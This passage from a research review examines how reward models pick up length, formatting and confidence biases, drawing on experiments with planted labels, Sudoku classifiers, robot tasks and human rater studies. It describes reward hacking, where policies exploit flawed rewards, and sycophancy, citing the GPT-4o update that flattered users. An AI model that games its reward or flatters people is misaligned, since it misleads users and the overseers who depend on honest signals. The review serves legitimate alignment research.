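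The assumption that only length changed is doubtful. Claude wrote a new answer instead of padding the old one, and the extra words gave it room for useful analysis. If the new versions were better, and this alone made the excellent answers lose 10 points, L would be 8.3 points, or 41% of the original advantage. If writing to a word target instead made the new versions worse, and this alone made the excellent answers gain 5 points, length's share would be 78%. Yang and colleagues accept that their estimate cannot separate a bias towards length from a preference for the substance that longer answers may contain.

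Some details suggest that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, they chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was in the smallest quarter and 65.7% when it was in the largest. Apparently it mattered which answer was longer, but not by how much. The median comparison took only 1.9 minutes. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in three pairs, which would take about six minutes in total. Judging by the differences in length, the documents were typically between 1,000 and 2,000 words long, too much to read closely in that time. The researchers suggest that the lawyers' speed may partly reflect a habit of favouring longer answers. But an experienced lawyer can quickly see whether a document covers the right issues, and longer documents usually cover more of them.

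### Holding correctness or content fixed

Grade-school math offers a clearer standard, because a solution can get longer and still reach the right answer. *One Bias After Another* used Llama 3.1 8B to write a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each problem, then to expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. The paper measured how often reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the expansion.

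An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct solution was short (49.5%) but ranked it first 83.7% of the time when it was rewritten to be longer. The final answer was right in both versions, so the gain must have come from the rewriting. The four newer models did worse with the longer version.

Only the final answer stayed fixed in this test. The instruction for the longer version called for more explanation, more detail at each step and additional context. Some pupils would find that helpful, while others would find 477 words on a simple sum tiresome. A small model may also have introduced errors into the steps without changing the result. No people judged the solutions, so the test cannot show whether raters would share DeBERTa's preference for longer solutions or the newer models' preference for shorter ones.

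Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to hold all the content fixed. In their causal diagram, the prompt shapes an answer's content and length, which can also affect each other. The finished answer then determines the reward. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding filler sentences or repeating a point. Others changed the content but kept the length, for example by removing a necessary detail.

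Kim and colleagues tested for length bias using the rewrites that kept the meaning. When a reward model preferred the longer of two answers, they changed the length of one answer and checked whether the preference reversed. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of these rewrites reversed the preference. By this measure, 47.4% of 49,861 pairs were biased.

The figure of nearly half applies only to pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, where length bias is most likely to appear, and not to all preferences. The rewrites also included paraphrases and changes of format, such as turning prose into bullet points, which can affect a reward by themselves. A classifier checked that the meaning survived and rejected less than 1% of the rewrites, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient. Paraphrasing answers at the same length and counting the reversals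 would have been a useful control, because almost any rewording might change the winner of a close comparison.

The rewrites that changed only content could also have shown how often a loss of substance reverses a preference, but Kim and colleagues used them to retrain reward models instead. They tested no human raters, so their results show how reward models respond to length but not what people would have chosen.

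People can check whether a rewrite has damaged an answer. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three people rated each of 250 lengthened answers on whether it kept the original's facts and was still comparable in overall quality. Researchers can also test padding and real completeness side by side, as *Judging the Judges* does with AI raters. Running both tests on people would show whether those who prefer a complete answer to a cut-off copy also prefer a padded answer to the original.

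### How much of the human preference survives

The studies of people suggest that a preference for longer answers remains after controls when the longer answer contains more material. In the legal comparisons, this preference was about 13 percentage points. On the general instructions that Hu and colleagues used, about half of the advantage of detailed answers was associated with length. Neither figure measures a preference for length alone, since the added words may have been useful.

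People do not seem to like padding much. They preferred the longer version in only about a third of the counterfactual pairs described earlier. They may have disliked the padding itself, or the rewriting may have made the answers clumsy. Either way, if people had a strong general preference for longer answers, they should have chosen the longer version more often.

The kind of task probably matters too. Length had its largest measured effect on long legal documents, where completeness is valuable and hard to check quickly. It should matter less where a short answer is enough and a rater can easily read both answers. In an example from Hu and colleagues about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words, while people preferred a much shorter one. That is only one example, and the lawyers also differed from the other raters in expertise and in the answers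 they saw.

For mathematics and short factual questions, the controlled tests described here used only reward models or AI raters. A developer therefore can't assume that the legal result applies to those tasks, or that the 60% lean towards longer answers in a typical preference dataset comes entirely from raters liking length itself.

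## What happens when biases are added to or removed from labels

A reward model and its labels can both favour length without the labels having caused the model's preference. Researchers test whether they did by changing the labels and observing the effect on the model. They have either added pairs in which a cue such as length always wins, or removed pairs until the cue wins no more often than it loses.

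### What each view predicts

Let l be the log-odds with which the labels favour a cue, and r the log-odds with which the trained reward model favours it. A simple way to relate them is

$$r = b + k\,l$$

A model that copies the labels faithfully has k = 1 and b = 0, so its preference matches the labels at every dose. A model that exaggerates weak patterns has k above 1. If part of the preference comes from a source other than the labels, such as the backbone, b is not zero. The table shows the probability each model assigns to the answer with more of the cue when two answers are otherwise equal. The last column uses k = 1 and b = 0.41.

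| Labels favour the cue | Faithful copy | Doubles the lean | Adds a fixed lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 86% |

The last two models behave identically at 60%, so an experiment that tests only that level can't distinguish them. Adding a test with balanced labels would, because the model that doubles the lean in its labels would then show no lean, while the other still would.

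The dose here is how often the cue wins among pairs that differ in it, not how many such pairs there are. Suppose that in 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 pairs, only one answer has a list, and the answer with the list always wins. Those pairs are only 1% of the data, but a reward model that faithfully reproduced the labels would learn a very strong preference for lists. The number of such pairs affects how quickly and reliably a model learns that preference.

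### A few hundred formatted answers

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when pairs favouring bold text or lists are added to a reward model's training data. They started with 71,600 GPT-4-labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those containing the formatting under study. They then added pairs in which a formatted answer was labelled better than the same answer without the formatting. They trained reward models built on Llama 3 8B for one pass through each mixture and tested them on 200 pairs made in the same way as the added ones. The table shows how often the models preferred the formatted version. The numbers of added pairs are calculated from the percentages.

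| Pairs added | Share of base data | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A small number of labels can cause a format bias. About 100 pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points, and the next 900 raised it by only 8 more.

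Every added pair favoured the formatting and no other pair contained it, so a model that copied the labels faithfully would have preferred the formatted version in all 200 tests. The models preferred it less often than that, so they did not amplify the bias, even though less than 1% of the data moved them so far. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of pairs but kept the win rate at 100%, so their experiment measures how fast a model learns an easy cue and cannot be used to estimate k. Adding the same number of pairs whose winners differed in something harder to detect, such as a correct dosage, would have shown whether models learn formatting unusually fast.

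The first row of the table is relevant to b. With no bold text in the training data, the model chose bold 57.5% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted pairs doesn't fully remove the bias. The backbone is a plausible source, because this version of Llama already uses a lot of bold text when it writes. However, the leftover preference may be chance, because 57.5% of 200 pairs is only about two standard errors above 50%, and another of their models, trained after they deleted pairs with bold text or lists, chose bold 49.0% of the time.

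When Zhang and colleagues kept the original formatted pairs and added nothing, the model chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Most of the format bias therefore depended on those pairs, although bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of responses. A model that copied the bias in its labels and one that amplified it could both produce these figures, because win rates don't measure how strong a preference is.

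Changing the data to correct some biases can change others. Zhang and colleagues compared an existing reward model with a version that other researchers had trained further on OffsetBias, which targets several biases but not formatting. The preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Tasks with a known right answer

With ordinary preference data, nobody can be sure which labels are mistakes. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using Sudoku, where the rules determine whether a completed grid is valid. Its reward model was a classifier that took a single grid as input, and the reward was the classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

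In one experiment, they trained a classifier on a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Among those labelled valid, they planted 500 invalid grids that ended in 7, and no other grid in the data ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on unseen grids from the same source, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. Only 0.05% of the training labels were wrong, but as with the lists, every training example with the cue had the same label, so a classifier that faithfully copied the labels would have made the same mistake.

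Policy training then made the error more common. About 85% of the trained policy's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A model that only imitated the grids labelled valid, including the planted errors, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

Pang and colleagues also ran an experiment with no wrong labels. They used 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, but 99.9% of the invalid ones repeated a number in the last row, so checking that row was almost enough to classify the whole dataset. Early in policy training, 92.8% of the policy's grids without a repeat in the last row were invalid, yet the classifier gave these invalid grids an average reward of 0.983. In the training data, about 99.9% of grids without such a repeat were valid, so the high reward agreed with the labels, and the bias came from the choice of examples. That choice doesn't explain everything, because invalid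 grids that did have a repeat in the last row still received an average reward of 0.67. The classifier seems to have handled unfamiliar grids badly in general.

A bias can appear even when the labels contain no information about the cue. When every training grid ended in 1, the classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other digits.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* rules out rater error by labeling preference pairs according to the true reward for simulated robot tasks. Each reward model learned from 52,326 pairs. The researchers trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

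| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the failures came from the rewards rather than the policy training. In the reaching task, joint speed correlated slightly with good performance in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a slight positive weight. The policy then spun the arm far faster than it moved in any of that data. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction. The robot carried the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

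These failures could occur even with correct labels, and a slight weight on the wrong feature was enough once policy training pushed that feature to extremes. Simulated rater errors still made the policies much worse, even when the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input helped greatly. Removing them is harder with text, because length and tone are part of the answer.

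The robot and Sudoku results fit the proof described earlier that a model usually keeps some weight on irrelevant features that correlate with quality. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) points out that this can happen even when every label is correct.

### Cues that are only sometimes right

The experiments that injected formatting and grids ending in 7 used perfectly reliable cues. Two studies from 2025 used less reliable ones. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* used question-answering pairs and varied how often agreeing with the user coincided with a correct answer. Under the worst test conditions, an ordinary reward model did about as badly as random scores. That model was a small network on top of BERT, an older language model, so larger reward models may do better.

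*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a sycophantic phrase to varying shares of the training data. The standard Bradley-Terry reward model was generally less accurate on natural examples than two alternatives designed to resist such cues, particularly when the share was high.

Both results suggest that a reward model's bias rises and falls, at least roughly, with the bias in its labels. Neither study compared the strength of the learned preference with that of a model that copied the labels faithfully, and such a model would also fail when a cue that was useful in training became misleading. A small change to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues would measure k. It would fix the number of list pairs at, say, 1,000, label the list as the better response in 500, 600, 800 or all of them, and compare the model's score differences with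 the log-odds in the labels.

Some studies add balanced pairs to data that still favours the cue. If the bias partly persists, that is not evidence against copying, because the combined labels still favour the cue. Suppose lists win 60% of 1,000 pairs, and a developer adds 1,000 otherwise equal pairs in which lists win half the time. Lists now win 55% of all the pairs, so a model that copies the labels faithfully keeps about half of its original preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the version with the cue loses, and cut the average gap between the models' and people's win rates from 20.5 points to 10.0. The same caution applies to the gap that remained.

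Balanced pairs also differ in how much they correct. For a pair in which either answer is equally likely to win, Moya and colleagues show that training pushes the score difference m towards zero with a strength proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

This is 0.38 when m is 2, 0.10 when m is 0.41, and zero when the model already scores the answers equally. In their hotel task, 300 balanced pairs with the largest score differences helped more than 750 random ones. The number of corrective pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much correction they provide.

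### Balancing the length of winners

Singhal and colleagues removed the imbalance by sorting pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in answer length, then discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost in each bin. In the re-pairing experiment described earlier, they kept the original pairs and added 25% more, in which a rejected answer was labeled better than an answer to an unrelated prompt. Each cell below shows the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs, then the correlation of its scores with length.

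| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Re-paired answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing the labels eliminated the positive correlation with length. This counts against the idea that the backbone or the training procedure favours length regardless of the labels, though the WebGPT model's accuracy was so close to chance that it had learned very little. If longer answers are usually better but win only half the time, the labels must favour the shorter of two equally good answers, which would explain the slightly negative correlations. These results don't show whether reward models copy the length bias in their labels or double it, since either would produce no preference once the labels are balanced.

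Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and there are several possible reasons. One is that the models had less data, but the reduction may have been small. On WebGPT, the longer answer had won 55.7% of the time, so balancing needs to discard only about 11% of the pairs if the imbalance is similar in every bin. The figures are about 19% for Stack and 26% for RLCD. A loss of 11% seems too small to bring WebGPT accuracy down from 61.5% to nearly chance.

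Balancing may also have removed a real signal. If longer answers often win because they are more complete, discarding those pairs discards evidence about completeness. As cited earlier, *Reward Bias Substitution* found that balancing more than doubled failures on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer, which suggests such a loss. But the unseen pairs presumably still favoured longer answers, so a model that ignored length would lose accuracy on them even if raters were always wrong to prefer length.

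Policy training results help somewhat in choosing between these reasons. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard policy, and AI judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. The balanced reward model was less accurate but led to answers the judges preferred, so much of the accuracy it lost on Stack had probably come from rewarding length itself. On RLCD, the judges preferred the balanced policy's answers only 44% of the time, so balancing may have removed something useful there.

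The effect of losing data is easier to isolate for formatting. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in each of four test categories. When they instead kept all the pairs and trained a separate part of the model to absorb the effect of formatting, the preferences for bold and lists fell to 50.5% and 53.0% with almost no loss of accuracy. Deletion probably lowered accuracy because it left too little data. But their test left out pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, so they couldn't tell whether formatting itself carried useful information.

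Re-pairing lowered the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The added pairs push slightly against length, as noted earlier, but on WebGPT they would probably lower the longer answer's win rate only from 55.7% to 53 or 54%, which reduces the log-odds by at most about 40%. A fall in correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 means that length's weight relative to everything else in the score fell by nearly two-thirds. The new pairs probably taught the model to reward answers that fit their prompts, so length made up less of the score. The absolute reward for an extra sentence may have changed much less.

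### Why the correlation survived on RLCD

On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62, even though longer answers now won no more often than shorter ones. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments against pure copying. The labels had no overall preference for length to copy, so the argument doesn't depend on comparing two preferences of different strengths. Singhal and colleagues take the result as a sign that easy features can dominate a reward model even when the data is balanced.

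The backbone is unlikely to be the cause, because the same Llama-7B model showed no such preference after balancing on the other two datasets. How the correlation was measured is a more serious problem. RLCD's rejected answers came from prompts meant to make them worse, so the balanced pairs could still teach a reward model to value detail. The researchers measured the correlation on newly generated answers, and if the longer ones were also more detailed, scores would rise with length even if the model didn't reward length itself.

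Labels that are balanced across a whole dataset can also be imbalanced within parts of it. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the time on requests for advice and 20% on simple factual questions. If the two are equally common, the longer answer wins 50% overall, but a reward model that reproduced the labels faithfully would still strongly favour longer advice. A test made up mostly of requests for advice would show a large length bias. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports a related limit of its own method, which cancels the average difference in style between winners and losers but not the effect of a correlation between style and fact.

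RLCD may be especially prone to such hidden patterns because its pairs are made with two kinds of prompt. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that when all the pairs came from two language models, training improved the policy's measured rewards without a matching improvement in its performance. The researchers suggest that such pairs differ in systematic ways besides quality, and RLCD's pairs could too. Testing the balanced reward model on pairs that differ only in padding would show whether it rewards length itself or something that goes with it.

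No rater labelled RLCD, so its result is also weak evidence about human preferences. The study of identity prefixes by Kumar and colleagues is more relevant because its labels came from people. Adding pairs with random prefixes nearly removed the preference between "woman" and "man" but produced a marked preference for answers with no prefix. The added labels don't explain this preference, because the winning answer was equally likely to have any of the prefixes or none. The preference may be very weak, since the test counted wins rather than their margins, and accuracy hardly changed. It may also match what people want. Kumar and colleagues assumed that a prefix would not change anyone's choice, but no one had judged the altered answers, and readers might well prefer legal advice that doesn't open with a statement of the writer's sex.

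## Are rater preferences for length and confidence mistakes?

Experiments that change the labels can show where a reward model got a preference, but not whether the preference is a mistake. To judge that, a developer needs some standard other than the raters' choices.

### Three standards for one choice

Rater preferences can be judged by at least three standards: what the rater chose at the time, what the same rater would choose after checking the facts or thinking it over, and what serves the user later, whether or not the user finds out. Preference labels record only the first.

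Suppose someone asks how to raise the pressure in a boiler. A short answer gives three correct steps, and a long one adds a paragraph on what to do if the pressure drops again. In the earlier example of the clicking bicycle, suppose the cause is a loose pedal. The firm answer wrongly blames the bottom bracket, while the hedged answer suggests checking the pedals too. A rater picks the long answer about the boiler and the firm answer about the bicycle.

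| Standard | Long boiler answer | Firm bicycle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice at the time | The rater picks it | The rater picks it |
| Choice after checking | Could go either way, since both answers are correct | The rater rejects it |
| Effect on the user later | Helps if the pressure drops again, otherwise wastes half a minute | Costs the user a new bracket |

Checking the answers settles the bicycle case for nearly everyone, but two people who have checked every word of the boiler answers can still disagree about whether the long one is better without either being mistaken.

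Researchers can also measure how much raters' preferences change when they check the facts. If raters pick firm answers 60% of the time on first reading and 52% after looking up the facts, the log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.08. That drop of 0.33 is the part of the preference that raters would give up after checking. Nobody seems to have measured this change for length or confidence in chatbot answers.

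### When people want the longer answer

Some prompts ask for a particular length, which makes length part of the task. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, reports that fine-tuned language models often fail to follow such instructions. Their method trains a reward model to judge how well one answer fits two prompts, one of which adds a length requirement. They aim to teach the model to respond to requests about length without rewarding length in general.

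Most prompts mention no length, and the evidence there is harder to read. The figures cited earlier on the cost of correcting for length come from Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained reward models built on Vicuna-7B with the human choices in WebGPT, and tried two existing corrections. One balances the data by length. The other, ODIN, gives the model separate outputs for quality and length and then discards the length output. Their own method keeps both outputs and lets the prompt decide how much length counts:

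$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here q is the quality score, ℓ is the length score, and w(x) is a weight that the model computes from the prompt alone. The last two columns show how often each model disagreed with the rater.

| Training method | Accuracy | Failures when the rater chose the longer answer | Failures when the rater chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
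| Balanced by length | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the rater chose the longer answer "length-sensitive", and argue that the two corrections suppressed a legitimate preference. But they sorted the pairs by the rater's choice, not by what the prompt needed. A rater who picked the longer answer without reading either one would also produce a "length-sensitive" pair. Always picking the longer answer would match the rater on every length-sensitive pair and on none of the others, so almost any method that weakens the reward for length will do worse on the length-sensitive pairs and better on the rest. Zhao and colleagues make the same point in defence of their own correction, which also lost accuracy where raters had chosen the longer answer.

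The fall of three or four points in overall accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because a model that ignores length will match fewer of the raters' choices even if they were wrong to prefer longer answers.

The new method's scores had almost no overall correlation with length (−0.02), yet it predicted raters' choices slightly better than the ordinary model. Raters may therefore want length on some prompts and not on others, as they would if they were responding to what each question needs. But a habit of taking shortcuts could also vary with the prompt, because some answers are harder to check. The gain in accuracy also didn't hold for every backbone, as the ordinary model was more accurate by 1.2 points with Llama 3 8B and by 0.3 points with Vicuna-13B.

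Bu and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models and had GPT-4o compare the results. The policy from the balanced reward model lost to the ordinary one 45% of the time and won 25%, while the ODIN policy came out about even. The balanced policy's answers may have been too short to be useful, averaging 125 tokens against 261 for the ordinary policy. GPT-4o may also favour length itself, and no users judged the answers.

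### Choices with no settled preference behind them

A choice can also be neither a real preference nor a mistake about one. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. A genuine preference reflects a lasting value or taste. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the task.

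Ghafouri and colleagues propose using consistency to tell apart genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes and artefacts. A researcher can show a rater the same item twice, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask about related items. They would train on genuine preferences, treat constructed ones with caution, and drop or discount non-attitudes. For artefacts, they would repair the questionnaire or screen the raters.

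In PRISM, 44 cases were found in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of these, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

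Those proportions do not apply to preference labels in general, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. In the second dataset, about 71% of ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other. Raters probably also find it harder to repeat a score out of 100 than a choice between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one answer is clearly better, raters' choices probably reflect stable preferences. They did not test preferences for length or confidence.

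Their distinction seems most useful for pairs that are nearly equal in substance, where a rater with no opinion may fall back on length or tone. This tendency may be real in that it recurs. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They object to training on variation that depends on irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers.

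### Hedges and firm statements

Raters may dislike expressions of doubt more than they like expressions of confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, plain statements did slightly better than expressions of certainty, and hedges did worst. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all of these choices came from people.

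A reward model trained on these datasets ranked the three kinds of wording in the same order. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. The 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to choosing the plain one almost every time, whereas the labels favored plain wording only slightly. The reward model seems to have amplified the raters' preference, but the openings stopped before naming a city, and a reward model may score such fragments oddly.

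Raters' dislike of hedges may be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the hedged texts in the datasets were worse in other ways, but their tests suggest that those texts could have been. When nine language models from 2023 answered four-option questions, their hedged answers were right 32% of the time and their confident ones 53%. A rater who couldn't check the answers would therefore be right more often by choosing confident ones, even though nearly half of those were wrong.

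Confident wording is useful when it tracks accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with help from an AI agent. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up. When the agent sounded sure only when it was right, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. In another version, the agent confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the correct decision 76% of the time in the unreliable rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though the wording was reliable again. When the agent had instead hedged on five right answers, players made the correct decision 98% of the time afterwards. Each version had only 25 players, but the results suggest that false confidence does more lasting damage than needless doubt.

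Zhou and colleagues call the players in the overconfident version overreliant because they relied on 81% of the confident answers in the early rounds, though only 66% of those answers were right. But with these payoffs, relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right gains 0.32 points on average, so players who didn't know the capitals could hardly do better than to trust every confident answer. The problem was the agent's wording, which had become less informative.

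For a rater who can't check the answers, choosing the firmer one may be the best strategy across many pairs and still favour a falsehood in some of them, especially as crowdworkers tend to miss errors in assertive answers. Training on those choices makes the strategy less reliable. The policy learns that firm wording earns reward whether or not the claim is sound, so firm wording gradually stops being evidence that it is.

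Length can mislead people in the same way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident in an AI's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. If a rater picks the longer answer because it seems more likely to be true, fact-checking can show that this choice was also a mistake.

### Agreeable answers that serve people worse

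The clearest evidence that people can like a response without benefiting from it later comes from models agreeing with users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began fully withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company now believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term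 feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

This is the company's early assessment, and the company published no figures from the trial. It had also changed the model's memory and training data in the same update. The considered judgement came from testers and the company, so the case does not show that the users who had liked the model changed their minds. But if the account is right, the main reward signal counteracted flattery, and users' approval helped to introduce it.

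In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends.

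Some of those 800 people may have been in the right. Two further experiments avoided that problem by using imagined dilemmas in which an online community had already judged the person to be wrong. The effects on people's judgements were larger in those experiments. All three experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so the differences could come from the harm of flattery, the benefit of criticism, or both.

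In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging version more often mentioned objective advice. This looks like a genuine preference, since people had tried the alternatives and gave a sensible reason.

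But they could not have known the later effects. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. The sycophantic AI did not reduce the time people spent with others.

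*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model with four sets of instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet people who discussed policy questions with the accuracy-first version rated it 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect, on a five-point scale, than people who used the other versions rated theirs.

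Naveed and Fain warn that users did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, because accuracy was measured in a separate test. The users may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement. They also approved of the extra-sycophantic version no more than the default one. In a second study, 198 people each revised emails with one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably, so on that task the version people liked best did not lead to measurably worse work.

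Asking people later can correct some of these judgements. *RLHS* (2025) compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. Training on immediate feedback led to higher satisfaction at the time, but worse ratings in hindsight, less real benefit and more regret.

Hindsight doesn't reveal every mistake, though, because people can't regret an error they haven't discovered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users' thumbs-up rates were higher for conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions than for conversations in general. Approval was well below average when users had actually adopted the AI's value judgements or acted on its advice, but those cases were often identified because users expressed regret. Approval stayed above average when a conversation had actually distorted a user's view of reality.

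### Why confidence needs a different test from length

A claim is true or false whatever the rater thinks of it, so we can test whether an answer's confidence was justified. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and we penalise a stated confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stating 90% gives an average penalty of

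$$0.6 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.33$$

Stating 60% gives 0.24, the lowest possible value. A rater who prefers the version that states 90% has made a mistake about how far to trust the answer, even if that version is more pleasant to read. The same test counts against needless hedging. If the answer has a 95% chance of being right, the version that states 90% is much better than the one that states 60%, and a rater is right to prefer the firmer version.

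The right length for an answer depends on what the reader already knows, how much time they have and what they want to do, and no comparable calculation gives it. A preference for length is an error if the extra words add nothing the reader wants, or if the reader takes them as a sign of truth. Otherwise it may be a reasonable wish for detail, and better content seems to explain part of the preference in the human studies described earlier.

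Developers who treat length and confidence as one problem can make overconfidence, the more serious fault, worse. Some users might want longer answers, but nobody benefits from a model that becomes more confident and less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment that trained a small Llama model against a public reward model, with a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change.

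## What each origin implies for repair

Each explanation of a bias points to a different part of the process, and so to a different repair.

| Origin of the bias | Remedy it suggests | Would more labels of the same kind help? | Likely result if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters really prefer the cue | Ask raters a different question, or set an explicit norm | No, they would only measure the same preference more precisely | The labels change, but the trained model still favours the cue |
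| Raters take shortcuts | More time, more expertise, help with checking | No, hurried raters err in the same direction | Careful raters choose the same answers at greater cost |
| Training exaggerates a weak pattern | Balanced data or regularisation | Usually, because exaggeration tends to shrink as data grows | The model loses a preference that raters had good reason to hold |
| The backbone already favoured the cue | Another base model, or more preference pairs | Yes, if the pairs contain information about the cue | The bias returns in the new model |
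| An AI rater favoured the cue | Audit the AI rater, then correct or replace it | No, unless a different rater supplies them | Human labels cost more and favour the cue just as strongly |

An explicit norm is a rule the developer sets for how a cue should count, regardless of what the raters chose. Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from relying heavily on one feature.

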